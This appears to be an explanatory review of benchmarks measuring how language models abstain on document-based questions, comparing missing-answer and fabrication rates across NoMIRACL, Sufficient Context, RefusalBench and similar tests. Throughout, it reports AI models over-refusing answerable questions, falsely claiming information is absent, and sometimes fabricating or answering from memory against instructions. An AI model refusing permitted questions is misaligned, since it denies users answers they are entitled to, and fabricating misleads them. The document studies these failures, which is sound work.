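| Model | 2k tokens | 16k | 64k | 128k | 256k | 512k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 70.4 | 89.6 | – | – |
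| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4 | 5.8 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 57.9 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 36.2 | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 15.4 | – | – |

In the example, the text gives the star's true width as 412 thousand kilometers, so the right reply is to correct the figure. If the other questions follow the same design, every refusal in the table failed to give an answer that was in the text. Eliav also asked a fixed set of 20 questions at every length, and refusals rose there too, so harder questions in the longer texts did not cause the rise.

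Inability to find facts doesn't explain all of these refusals. At 64,000 tokens, all five models answered at least 98% of the plain recall questions correctly, yet Haiku refused 70.4% of the questions with a false premise. Both kinds of question were about similar attributes of the same imaginary world. The phrasing of a question can evidently determine whether the model uses a fact it can find.

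With longer inputs, refusals also affected plain recall. Given 512,000 tokens in markdown, a simple formatting style, Sonnet 5 got 20 of 60 recall answers wrong. Three in four of those were "insufficient information", so the missing-answer rate was about 25% and the wrong-answer rate about 8%. Counting only factual errors would leave out most of these failures.

At 2,000 tokens, Haiku recalled nearly every fact and refused no false-premise questions, so its correct refusals on absent facts show that it could tell them from facts in the text. At 128,000 tokens, it refused nine in ten false-premise questions, so its zero fabrication rate on absent facts is much weaker evidence of that ability. Eliav raises the same concern about models that decline everything.

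The same Haiku model fabricated answers to about 17% of the unanswerable questions about Balzac. The difference probably comes from the tasks. A reader can make a plausible guess about a character in a novel, but knowledge from outside the text doesn't help with the width of an imaginary star. The Balzac prompt also asked for the most logical answer.

A longer text can also make fabrication more common. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) tested four models on 1,500 questions about facts that a patient's record did not state. The models still answered between 0.6% and 11.7% of these questions when they saw only the last visit, and between 9.3% and 30.2% when they saw the full record. Perhaps a fuller record contains more details that look like an answer. This test has no answerable questions, so a model that always refused would score 100%.

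### Gentler wordings

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suggest that a softer instruction, telling the model to be accurate without insisting that it refuse, might recover some of the lost answers but also increase fabrication. They did not test this. Other studies have compared instruction wordings, but on different tasks and mostly with smaller models.

In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool returned a one-line message that it had no good result. On unanswerable questions, models abstained 92.5% of the time when the message directly ordered them not to answer, 83.7% when it gave a short explanation, and 29.2% when it gave a soft warning, which was 4.8 points more than with no warning. The soft warning's mild tone may not be the reason for its low rate, because that version left the passages in view and the models relied on them. These figures don't show how much each wording hurt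 performance on answerable questions.

*AbstentionBench* found a prompt that seemed to avoid this trade-off. It described the situations in which the model should not answer, and instructed it to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. Models abstained more often without answering significantly fewer of the questions they should have answered. Unlike "Not mentioned in the text or story", "I don't know" makes no claim about the document, so a model that used it mistakenly would be abstaining rather than making a false statement about the text. It is unknown whether the result would hold for a text of 272,000 tokens.

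*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. Three small models received five passages per question and had to fill in a form with a field for "answer" or "abstain". One prompt had no further instructions about abstaining, while another added a rule to abstain if the context did not contain enough information.

The form alone prevented most fabrication. When none of the passages held the answer, the models answered less than 4% of the time in five of the six combinations of model and question set, so the rule could reduce fabrication only slightly there. In the sixth, Phi-4-mini answered 26.7% of the time, and the rule cut this to 1.0%. But when all the passages supported the answer, the rule also reduced the share of questions that the models answered, from 91.7% to 79.3%.

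Of those 378 withheld answers, 54.2% had been wrong without the rule and 45.8% had been correct, so the rule blocked slightly more wrong answers than correct ones. When Setiawan altered a passage to support a false answer, the rule also cut the share of such questions that the models answered from 58.2% to 41.6%. For a developer worried mainly about absent answers, a visible option to abstain may be a better first step than a strict rule.

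Telling the models to reason about the evidence before deciding did not recover the lost answers. When two of the five passages were irrelevant, false abstentions on questions the models had shown they could answer rose from 8.7% with the rule alone to 11.5% with reasoning added. In *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems*, by contrast, reasoning first reduced false refusals. The two studies used different models and documents, so developers would have to test the step on their own systems.

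## Two error rates for retrieved passages in 18 languages

In *Knowing When You Don't Know*, Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023) gave models a few retrieved passages in 18 languages, rather than one long text as in the Balzac experiment. Their benchmark, NoMIRACL, which they revised in 2024, is an early example of a test that reports separate error rates for questions the passages answer and questions they don't.

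### Building the two sets of questions

The researchers hired 31 native speakers as annotators. Each read a 100-word excerpt from Wikipedia in their own language and wrote a question that the excerpt raised but, ideally, did not answer. A search system then retrieved up to ten passages from that language's Wikipedia, and the annotators judged whether each one answered the question. Questions with at least one relevant passage form the "relevant subset", and those with none form the "non-relevant subset".

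The question "When was the food pyramid first introduced?" is in the relevant subset, because one passage dates the first pyramid to 1974 in Sweden. "What does the AC button on the calculator stand for?" is in the non-relevant subset. The search found the article on calculators, but nothing in it explains the button.

The model only has to cover the passages it is given, so a question can count as unanswerable even if another Wikipedia article answers it. The unanswerable questions are realistic, since people wrote them without trying to trick anyone and the passages are usually on the right topic. For a question about the winner of the 2022 Abel Prize, a mathematics award, six of the ten passages came from the article on the prize, but none named that winner.

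The labels contain some errors. When reviewers rejudged a sample of the passages, they agreed with the original labels a little over 80% of the time. A question is unanswerable only if every passage lacks the answer, so one overlooked passage can make a model's correct reply look like a mistake.

### The formulas

The models did not have to answer the questions. The prompt asked them to reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know", which gives four outcomes:

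| | "Yes, answer is present" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant subset** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| **Non-relevant subset** | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Thakur and colleagues define two rates:

hallucination rate = FP / (FP + TN)

error rate = FN / (FN + TP)

The error rate is the share of answerable questions that get the reply "I don't know". The reply is worded as an abstention, but the only alternative is "Yes, answer is present", so in practice it also means that the passages don't contain an answer.

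The hallucination rate is the closest equivalent to a fabrication rate, but the model has only indicated that an answer is there. Having to write the answer out might expose the mistake.

NoMIRACL has no equivalent of the wrong-answer rate. A model could reply "Yes" to the food pyramid question and then give the wrong date, 1992, which another passage mentions as the year of the American version. The test would still count the "Yes" as correct. The researchers did not grade full answers because they thought doing so reliably would require experts in each subject.

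The formulas also leave out replies that fit neither option, which matters for weaker models. LLAMA-2-13B repeated the question or the instructions for 64.8% of the unanswerable questions in English, and replied "Yes" to 34.8%. It never replied "I don't know", so the formula gives it a hallucination rate of 100%.

### Models that favored one reply

The researchers tested models from 2023 and 2024 on up to 250 questions per language from each subset. Averaged over the 18 languages, Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest hallucination rate, 17.4%, but an error rate above 40%. LLAMA-3-8B had a hallucination rate of 26.8% and an error rate of 45.3%. LLAMA-2-70B had an error rate below 10% but a hallucination rate above 80%. The researchers considered GPT-4 the best compromise, although its hallucination rate was 35.5%.

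LLAMA-2-70B missed few answers because it almost always replied "Yes". In English, it did so for all the answerable questions and for 97.6% of the unanswerable ones. To check for this, we can subtract one "Yes" rate from the other:

gap = (1 − error rate) − hallucination rate

The gap is zero for a model that ignores the passages, whichever reply it gives more often, and 100 points for a perfect model. For English replies, the gap was 2.4 points for LLAMA-2-70B, 52.4 for GPT-4 and 51.6 for Mixtral. GPT-4 and Mixtral were therefore about equally good at distinguishing the two kinds of question, but GPT-4 replied "Yes" more often.

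### Three changes to Mistral's prompt

The researchers then tried three changes to the prompt for Mistral-7B, a small open model, one at a time. One told the model at the start that it was an evaluator. Another repeated the instructions and the question after the passages. The last asked for a step-by-step explanation before the reply. The table shows average percentages, with the gap in points:

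| Prompt | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 25.5 | 34.5 |
| Role added | 48.7 | 19.2 | 32.1 |
| Instructions repeated | 55.9 | 10.3 | 33.8 |
| Explanation first | 30.3 | 33.8 | 35.9 |

Every prompt change reduced one error and increased the other. For every 100 questions of each kind, repeating the instructions would recover about 15 missed answers but add about 16 false "Yes" replies. Asking for an explanation would prevent about 10 false "Yes" replies but lose about 8 answers. The gap between the rates of correct and false "Yes" replies stayed between 32 and 36 points, so the prompts mostly changed how readily the model replied "Yes" and barely affected how well it distinguished the two kinds of question. A developer who looked only at the error rate would have concluded that repeating the instructions fixed more than half of the model's mistakes.

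Repeating the instructions had the same effect in all 18 languages. Asking for an explanation made the model more cautious in 15 of them but less cautious in Finnish, Swahili and Yoruba, where it had been missing many answers. In Finnish, the error rate fell from 38.0% to 32.0% while the hallucination rate rose from 16.1% to 31.5%. In Telugu, where the model had been replying "Yes" to most questions, the hallucination rate fell from 74.0% to 36.4% and the error rate rose from 17.6% to 48.8%. Asking for an explanation seems to have made the model behave more similarly across languages, which may be one reason studies disagree about whether reasoning first adds or removes false refusals.

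This trial does not prove that a prompt can only reduce one error by increasing the other, because it used one small model and the original prompt was confusing. The prompt began "If any of the contexts answers the question" and then offered both replies, so the model had to infer that "I don't know" was for when none did. A clearer prompt might have helped the model distinguish the two cases. *AbstentionBench* found a prompt that increased abstention without a significant loss of answers.

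The results may also be specific to one release of the model. Mistral-7B missed 60.8% of the answerable questions in the paper's separate breakdown of English replies, which probably used an earlier version, compared with 8.0% under the original prompt in this trial.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples, did not reliably help either. After fine-tuning on NoMIRACL's development questions, which do not overlap with the test questions, LLAMA-3-8B's error rate fell from 45.3% to 34.7%, but its hallucination rate rose from 26.8% to 44.7%. Mistral-7B's error rate rose from 25.5% to 46.1%, and its hallucination rate rose from 40.0% to 44.3%. Unlike the prompt changes, fine-tuning made both models worse at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones, shrinking the gap from 27.9 to 20.6 points for LLAMA and from 34.5 to 9.6 for Mistral.

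The averages hide large swings in LLAMA's results for individual languages. One possible cause is the mix of development questions, which were mostly answerable in some languages and mostly unanswerable in others. The model may have partly learned which reply was usually right in each language:

| Language | Answerable share of development questions (%) | Hallucination rate, before → after (%) | Error rate, before → after (%) |
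|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 93 | 19.6 → 83.0 | 53.6 → 6.0 |
| Finnish | 93 | 10.5 → 70.0 | 61.2 → 8.8 |
| Russian | 82 | 26.8 → 85.4 | 46.4 → 8.3 |
| Telugu | 63 | 13.2 → 0.0 | 65.6 → 87.5 |
| Chinese | 27 | 64.4 → 20.0 | 6.0 → 50.4 |
| Hindi | 26 | 14.4 → 61.5 | 56.8 → 14.9 |
| Korean | 12 | 31.6 → 9.7 | 35.6 → 77.2 |

The results for five of these languages fit the explanation, but those for Hindi and Telugu moved the other way, and Mistral's results show no such pattern. Thakur and colleagues conclude only that this kind of training is "tricky". Training on equal numbers of both kinds of question in every language would test the explanation.

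### Differences between languages

Across the models, hallucination rates were lowest in Swahili and Yoruba. Thakur and colleagues suggest this is because these languages have small Wikipedias, so the search returns passages that are more obviously irrelevant. But for at least some models, a general tendency to reply "I don't know" is a better explanation. LLAMA-3-8B had its lowest hallucination rate, 1.6%, in Yoruba, but it also missed 91.7% of the answers that were in the passages.

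Some of the missed answers may never have reached the model. To fit ten passages into 4,096 tokens, the researchers cut each one to its first 375 tokens, so an answer near the end of a long passage could be cut off. This removes more text in some languages than in others, because a sentence can take many more tokens in one script than in another. The token count also depends on the model. Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025) report in *One ruler to measure them all* that one Tamil document came to 42,124 tokens for Gemini and 103,990 for Qwen.

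The ONERULER test hid numbers in books in 26 languages. The prompt instructed models to answer "none" if the requested number did not exist. In the simplest task the number was always there, yet adding this instruction reduced average accuracy by 32% at 128,000 tokens. Models often answered "none", a false absence claim, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high did so most often.

The accuracy gap between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest grew from 11% at 8,000 tokens to 34% at 128,000. The amount of available text does not fully explain the differences between languages, since models averaged 88% in Polish, 83.9% in English and 62.1% in Chinese on the longer texts.

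The language of the instructions also affected accuracy in ONERULER. With English books of 64,000 tokens, switching the instructions from English to Korean reduced accuracy from 91% to 71%. With Korean books of 128,000 tokens, switching them from Korean to English raised it from 61% to 78%. ONERULER's accuracy scores combine wrong and missing answers, so they don't show how much of each difference came from models wrongly answering "none". NoMIRACL always gave its instructions in English, so its results may not apply to a system with instructions in the user's language.

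*More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) reports a similar result in mathematics. When the prompt included a warning that some problems had no solution, the multilingual models wrongly declined solvable problems more often in French and Greek than in English.

### Over-abstention in Japanese and English

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and had them write full answers. Its "over-abstention rate" is the share of questions on which a model abstained, out of those it had enough information to answer. In the terms used here, it is a missing-answer rate.

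The test has 114 questions about invented companies, products and people, so a model can't answer from memory. Of these, 54 are answerable, another 54 are the same questions with the answering passages removed, and the remaining six have contradictory or cut-off evidence. Native speakers wrote the Japanese version, and GPT-5 translated it into English. Each answerable question comes with at least eight passages in random order, including all the relevant ones, so a failed search can't cause a missing answer.

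The table gives each model's over-abstention rate, followed by its accuracy on the 60 questions that it should decline or flag:

| Model | Japanese (%) | English (%) | Average (%) | Accuracy on the other 60, Japanese / English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.8 | 37.0 | 25.9 | 95.0 / 96.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.4 | 22.2 | 21.3 | 60.0 / 83.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.3 | 22.2 | 15.7 | 76.7 / 91.7 |
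| Gemma-3-27B | 16.7 | 7.4 | 12.0 | 73.3 / 85.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 13.0 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 90.0 / 91.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 8.3 | 85.0 / 93.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 5.6 | 11.1 | 8.3 | 86.7 / 90.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 88.3 / 91.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.7 | 9.3 | 6.5 | 90.0 / 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 76.7 / 88.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.4 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 76.7 / 81.7 |
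| o3 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 81.7 / 83.3 |
| o4-mini | 1.9 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 78.3 / 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 80.0 / 88.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 78.3 / 86.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at declining unanswerable questions, but it also declined answerable ones most often. It scored 65.0% on the answerable questions in English, so nearly all its failures there seem to have been missing answers rather than wrong ones. GPT-5 came within a few points of Claude on the 60 unanswerable questions with a quarter of Claude's over-abstention rate, so a cautious model doesn't always withhold so many answers.

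All 15 models handled the questions they should decline better in English than in Japanese, and nine also over-abstained more in English. Perhaps the translation weakened some of the verbal links between questions and passages. The sample is small, so each answerable question counts for almost two percentage points. GPT-4.1's average of 8.3% represents nine missing answers out of 108, while Claude's 25.9% represents 28. Most of the differences among the lower rows amount to a few replies.

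Tables were a common cause of over-abstention. When the researchers split a long table into several passages and shuffled them, nearly all the models failed to find the data, and they often abstained. Repeating the column headings in each passage did not solve the problem. Smaller models also tended to abstain when the answer required an inference, such as working out a company's 2024 rank from its 2025 rank and how many places it had risen.

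### Models from later in 2026

Newer models still differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. In *DeclineCraft*, Atharva Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on 1,000 English questions about the video game Minecraft (Nandan Thakur, who led the NoMIRACL work, is a different person). The models could search a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025. This copy contained the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about features that the wiki covered only later.

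The researchers ran some models both with and without a reasoning step, for a total of 40 configurations. With one search per question, 37 of these declined fewer than 5% of the answerable questions. The search missed the intended passage for 9% of the answerable questions, so some of these refusals were reasonable. The configurations correctly abstained on 13.0% to 87.7% of the unanswerable questions. Gemini 3 Flash declined 4.9% of the answerable questions and correctly abstained on 71.3% of the unanswerable ones. Gemma 4 31B without the reasoning step did better on both, at 4.3% and 83.3%.

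These refusal figures leave out one kind of false absence claim. A model's reply that an item in an answerable question did not exist in the game counted as an attempt to answer.

Models trained specifically to abstain showed the same trade-off as those in the NoMIRACL trials. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Atharva Thakur and colleagues found that, compared with the other models, such training moved models "along the trade-off frontier rather than beyond it".

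Missing answers can be far more common in a complete system with strict rules. *MTRACE* (2025) describes a French and English system that must trace every claim to a cited extract. In a test, the system refused all 10 unanswerable questions but also 18 of the 40 answerable ones, for a fabrication rate of 0% and a missing-answer rate of 45%. Many of those 18 refusals may have been justified by the text the system had, because the search often returned too little for broad questions, such as one about the consequences of the First World War.

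The newest models have so far been tested less directly. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic research and let them abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, the two ChatGPT 5.6 models almost never abstained, the Gemini models did so about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36.1–48.5% and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and by 11.1 points for Astra. The models had no documents to consult, so a model that abstained may not have known the answer, rather than failed to use one it was given.

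## Deciding when the retrieved text is enough to answer

An abstention is the model's mistake only if the model had enough text to answer. *Sufficient Context*, a Google study by Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), therefore sorted test cases by whether the retrieved text could answer the question before measuring how often models abstained. Joren and colleagues used a language model for most of these judgments and assessed the whole context together, whereas the NoMIRACL annotators had judged passages one at a time.

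### What counts as enough

By their definition, a question Q with context C has sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is plausible given the information in C. The definition can be applied without knowing the right answer.

Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. The context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France. A model may combine several facts, but it may not guess a missing one. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't establish where Bob was born. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is also insufficient.

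"Plausible" here means that an answer is of the right kind, whether or not it is true. If the search returned a page from an old draft of the tenant's lease that required sixty days' notice, the context would be sufficient even though the answer would be wrong.

Sufficiency also differs from answerability. If the search misses page 61, the retrieved text is insufficient even though the lease contains the answer. The model is then right to abstain, but the system as a whole has still missed an answer.

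### A rater that never sees the answer

To test whether a model could apply the definition, the researchers labeled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, without using reference answers or model replies. They made the cases hard; for instance, many of the insufficient contexts named the person or thing in the question.

Gemini 1.5 Pro then labeled the same pairs, using a prompt with instructions to list the questions it would have to settle, including any assumptions or arithmetic, answer them one at a time, and finish with a 1 or a 0. With one worked example, it matched the human label in 93.0% of cases, with four false positives and four false negatives. Without the example, its accuracy was 87.0%. Searching the context for the reference answer was 80.9% accurate, but a live system has no reference answer to search for.

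With 115 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rater's accuracy runs from about 87% to 96%. The researchers then used the rater on three question sets, but none of the 115 cases came from two of them, Musique and HotpotQA. Both consist largely of questions that require several linked facts, so the rater may be less accurate there.

### Equal abstentions, unequal mistakes

The table shows how five models from 2024 did on the hand-labeled cases, of which 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

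| Model | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 / 4.8 / 17.5 | 7.7 / 73.1 / 19.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

GPT-4o and Claude each abstained in 35 of the 115 cases, but Claude had enough text to answer in seven of its 35 and GPT-4o in only three. Gemini 1.5 Flash abstained most, 41 times, and also had enough text in three. A model's overall abstention rate therefore doesn't show how often it abstained when it had enough text to answer. Claude gave two wrong answers when it had enough text, compared with eight for GPT-4o. These are differences of a few replies, and a larger sample might not reproduce them.

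Even after the split, the abstention figures combine empty replies with variations of "I don't know", which Joren and colleagues counted together as "missing". Their software extracted the text after the phrase "The answer is:", so if a model left out that phrase, a good answer may have been counted as missing. A false claim that the information was absent would probably have been counted as missing too.

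The split matters even more on standard benchmarks. The Musique questions came from the set's official "answerable" subset, yet the rater judged the context insufficient for 55.4% of them. Anyone who relied on the "answerable" label would have counted every abstention on those questions as a mistake.

Still, models often answered correctly when the rater found the text insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 83.4% of the Musique questions right with sufficient context and 49.5% without. The rater will have wrongly marked some texts as insufficient, and some correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases the model filled a gap from memory. For example, one question asked which role the star of *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series, and the context listed the actresses but not their roles.

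The models had instructions to rely solely on the search results, so an answer from memory broke those instructions even when it was right. That does little harm with film trivia, but a model that fills gaps in a lease from its memory of other leases will fabricate answers.

### Moving the threshold

A system could simply abstain whenever the rater finds the context insufficient. Joren and colleagues rejected this because it would throw away all those correct answers. Their method treats sufficiency as one of two signals:

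1. The model answers and gives a confidence c between 0 and 1. For commercial models, the prompt asked for the two likeliest answers with their probabilities, and the researchers kept the likelier one. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and had the model judge five times whether its answer was correct.
2. A smaller rater labels the context sufficient (s = 1) or insufficient (s = 0). It reads 1,600 tokens at a time and accepts the whole context if any one piece is enough, so it may wrongly reject evidence that is spread over two pieces.
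3. A logistic regression, fitted to past cases, combines c and s into a score.
4. The system gives the answer if the score reaches a chosen threshold, and otherwise abstains.

The published regression predicts the chance that an answer is wrong. Turned around to give the chance p that it is right, it has the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁c + b₂s)).

Take an invented case with b₀ = −2, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 1.5, and eight questions:

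| Question | Confidence c | Sufficient context | Score p | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes | 0.90 | Right |
| B | 0.7 | Yes | 0.83 | Right |
| C | 0.5 | Yes | 0.73 | Right |
| D | 0.9 | No | 0.67 | Wrong |
| E | 0.2 | Yes | 0.52 | Right |
| F | 0.6 | No | 0.45 | Right |
| G | 0.4 | No | 0.31 | Wrong |
| H | 0.1 | No | 0.15 | Wrong |

With a threshold of zero, the system answers everything and gets five of eight right, or 62.5%. At 0.4 it withholds its answers to G and H, which were both wrong, and gets five of six right. At 0.7 it answers only A, B and C, all correctly, but five of the eight users get no answer. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.7 prevented one wrong answer but also withheld two right ones. It also left question E unanswered, although the retrieved text was enough to answer it.

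The sufficiency label is useful on question D. Ranked by confidence alone, D ties with A for first, and a system that answered only the three highest-ranked questions would get one of them wrong.

The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does w times as much harm as a right one does good, and an abstention counts as zero, answering is better than abstaining when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than w / (1 + w). The threshold is therefore 0.5 for w = 1 and 0.8 for w = 4, provided the scores are realistic probabilities.

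In the real tests, adding the label to the model's confidence raised accuracy on answered questions by more than 10% for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA when the system answered only its safest questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, the gain was over 5% when it answered about 70% of questions. Gemma gained nothing on Musique because the label had no weight in the regression. The results are plotted as accuracy against the share of questions answered, so they don't show how many withheld answers had sufficient context.

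The label may help partly because a model's confidence is less reliable when the passages are irrelevant. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* using the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, where lower is better. They measured confidence by how often a model's repeated answers to a question agreed. On English questions, the score was 0.026 when one of ten passages contained the answer and 0.192 when none did. Part of that difference arises because models are right more often when a passage contains the answer.

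### Training on "I don't know"

A threshold is applied outside the model and doesn't change its answers. Joren and colleagues also tried to train two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to abstain. They fine-tuned each on three versions of a set of 2,000 questions with retrieved text. The first version kept all the true answers. The second replaced 400 of them, chosen at random, with "I don't know". The third made the same replacement only where the rater had found the context insufficient, which should have taught the model when to abstain.

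The table gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers:

| Model | Training | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 19.6 / 53.6 / 26.8 | 36.8 / 40.4 / 22.8 |
| | True answers | 29.2 / 31.4 / 39.4 | 39.4 / 27.6 / 33.0 |
| | 20% "I don't know", random | 26.8 / 37.2 / 36.0 | 39.2 / 28.6 / 32.2 |
| | 20% "I don't know", insufficient context | 25.0 / 38.8 / 36.2 | 38.0 / 30.4 / 31.6 |
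| Mistral | None | 28.8 / 11.8 / 59.4 | 46.6 / 9.2 / 44.2 |
| | True answers | 31.4 / 0.0 / 68.6 | 43.4 / 0.0 / 56.6 |
| | 20% "I don't know", random | 23.0 / 1.2 / 75.8 | 41.6 / 0.8 / 57.6 |
| | 20% "I don't know", insufficient context | 23.0 / 2.2 / 74.8 | 41.2 / 2.0 / 56.8 |

On Musique, training on true answers increased Llama's correct answers by almost half, a gain of 9.6 percentage points. Wrong answers rose more, by 12.6 points, as abstentions fell by 22.2 points. Llama answered more often after training, but its accuracy on the questions it answered barely changed, from 42.2% to 42.6%.

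Adding "I don't know" answers to the training data restored some abstentions, though fewer than the original model had. Using these answers for examples with insufficient context, rather than for random examples, brought no visible benefit. On Musique, Llama gave fewer correct answers with the targeted approach than with the random one, and about as many wrong answers. Mistral barely learned to abstain, even though a fifth of its training answers were "I don't know".

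The procedure may have reduced abstention. Training was unstable, and the researchers kept whichever saved version of the model gave the most correct answers, which favors versions that answer more often. The table also doesn't separate abstentions by whether the retrieved text was sufficient, so it can't show whether the abstentions that disappeared were mistakes.

### Refusals that ignore the passages

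Training can also push a model the other way, into refusing questions that its passages answer. Zhou and colleagues studied over-refusal, but they define it by what the model already knows. They first asked a model each question repeatedly without any passages, to find out what it knew from memory. The over-refusal rate is the share of these known questions that the model then refuses.

Qwen-2.5-7B refused none of the questions it could answer from memory when given no passages, but 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant passages. Such refusals make a general assistant less useful, but they are correct for a system that answers from documents, since the passages don't contain the answer. The 35.5% rate therefore doesn't measure false "not found" answers.

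Another of their tests does bear on missing answers. In it, one of the ten passages held the answer, so every refusal was a missing answer. The table compares the original model with three trained versions, and all figures are percentages:

| Training | Known questions refused, ten irrelevant passages | All questions refused, one answering passage | Answered correctly, one answering passage |
|---|---|---|---|
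| None | 35.5 | 0.0 | 86.3 |
| R-tuning | 67.8 | 7.0 | 79.3 |
| With irrelevant passages | 27.0 | 23.0 | 64.3 |
| With answering passages | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.7 |

R-tuning trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. The version trained with irrelevant passages learned to give the true answer if it already knew it and to say "I don't know" otherwise. Both models therefore learned to refuse when they didn't remember the answer, and they sometimes refused even when a passage supplied it.

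The paper's headline accuracy of 78.7% for the version trained with irrelevant passages understates the damage, because it counts a refusal as correct whenever the model hadn't known the answer from memory, even when the text it was given contained the answer. That version answered only 64.3% of the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues advise caution with the refusal scores in this test.

Their remedy compares the model's uncertainty with and without the passages. If the model seems to know the answer already, it answers. Otherwise, the system may refuse. This cut the original model's over-refusal rate to 28.2%, from 77.0% with a single threshold. The comparison used only irrelevant passages, so it doesn't show how the method performs when the answer is in the text.

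### RefusalBench

In October 2025, Muhamed and colleagues released RefusalBench, which measures refusals of answerable questions, and tested over 30 models on it. They began with 100 questions that leading models had all answered correctly from a single passage. Language models then altered the question or the passage by following one of 176 recipes, which introduce ambiguity, contradictions, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail or requests for opinion.

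The alterations are mild, moderate or severe. A mild one leaves the question answerable, but the model should refuse to answer after a moderate or severe one. One example changes "the East India Company" in a question to "the company" and adds the Dutch East India Company to the passage, so the reader can't tell which company the question means. Four models wrote the alterations, and all four had to approve each one. An expert checked 180 of them and passed 93.1%.

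This produced 1,600 test items, 536 of them still answerable. A harder set of 1,506 items gives the model ten passages, at most five of them relevant. The table shows the percentage of answerable items that each model refused, followed by the percentage of unanswerable items that it answered:

| Model | One passage | Ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17.8 / 21.5 | 32.9 / 47.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.5 / 15.0 | 28.7 / 47.1 |
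| Nova Premier | 29.3 / 15.7 | 20.7 / 53.7 |
| Nova Pro | 29.3 / 13.6 | 79.6 / 10.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 32.2 / 10.9 | 26.4 / 47.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 33.0 / 11.0 | 42.4 / 35.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7 / 10.1 | 53.6 / 29.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.3 / 11.6 | 41.1 / 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8 / 4.3 | 89.1 / 6.0 |

With ten passages, GPT-4o refused 89.1% of the answerable items and 94.0% of the unanswerable ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Its 6.0% in the right-hand column looks like the safest result only because it refused almost everything. Claude 4 Sonnet distinguished them better, refusing 26.4% and 53.0% respectively.

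RefusalBench also requires models to give a reason code with each refusal, which makes it possible to identify false claims that information is missing. On average, the nine models in the table refused 34.3% of the answerable one-passage items, and in 21.0% the stated reason was that the information was missing. With ten passages, the figures were 45.9% and 21.8%. Most of the other false refusals objected to a false premise or an ambiguity that the text could have resolved.

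These rates are too high to apply to ordinary documents. Every answerable item contains a deliberate flaw that a careful reader has to see past, and the prompt lists six reasons to refuse, which may encourage refusals.

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that models can learn when to refuse, but their direct evidence is modest. They compared versions of the open OLMo models trained on example answers with versions also trained on people's or models' judgments of which reply was better. On average, the extra training added 2.8 percentage points to the share of unanswerable items that the models refused for the right reason. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for up to 4,096 tokens before replying raised that share by less than one point.

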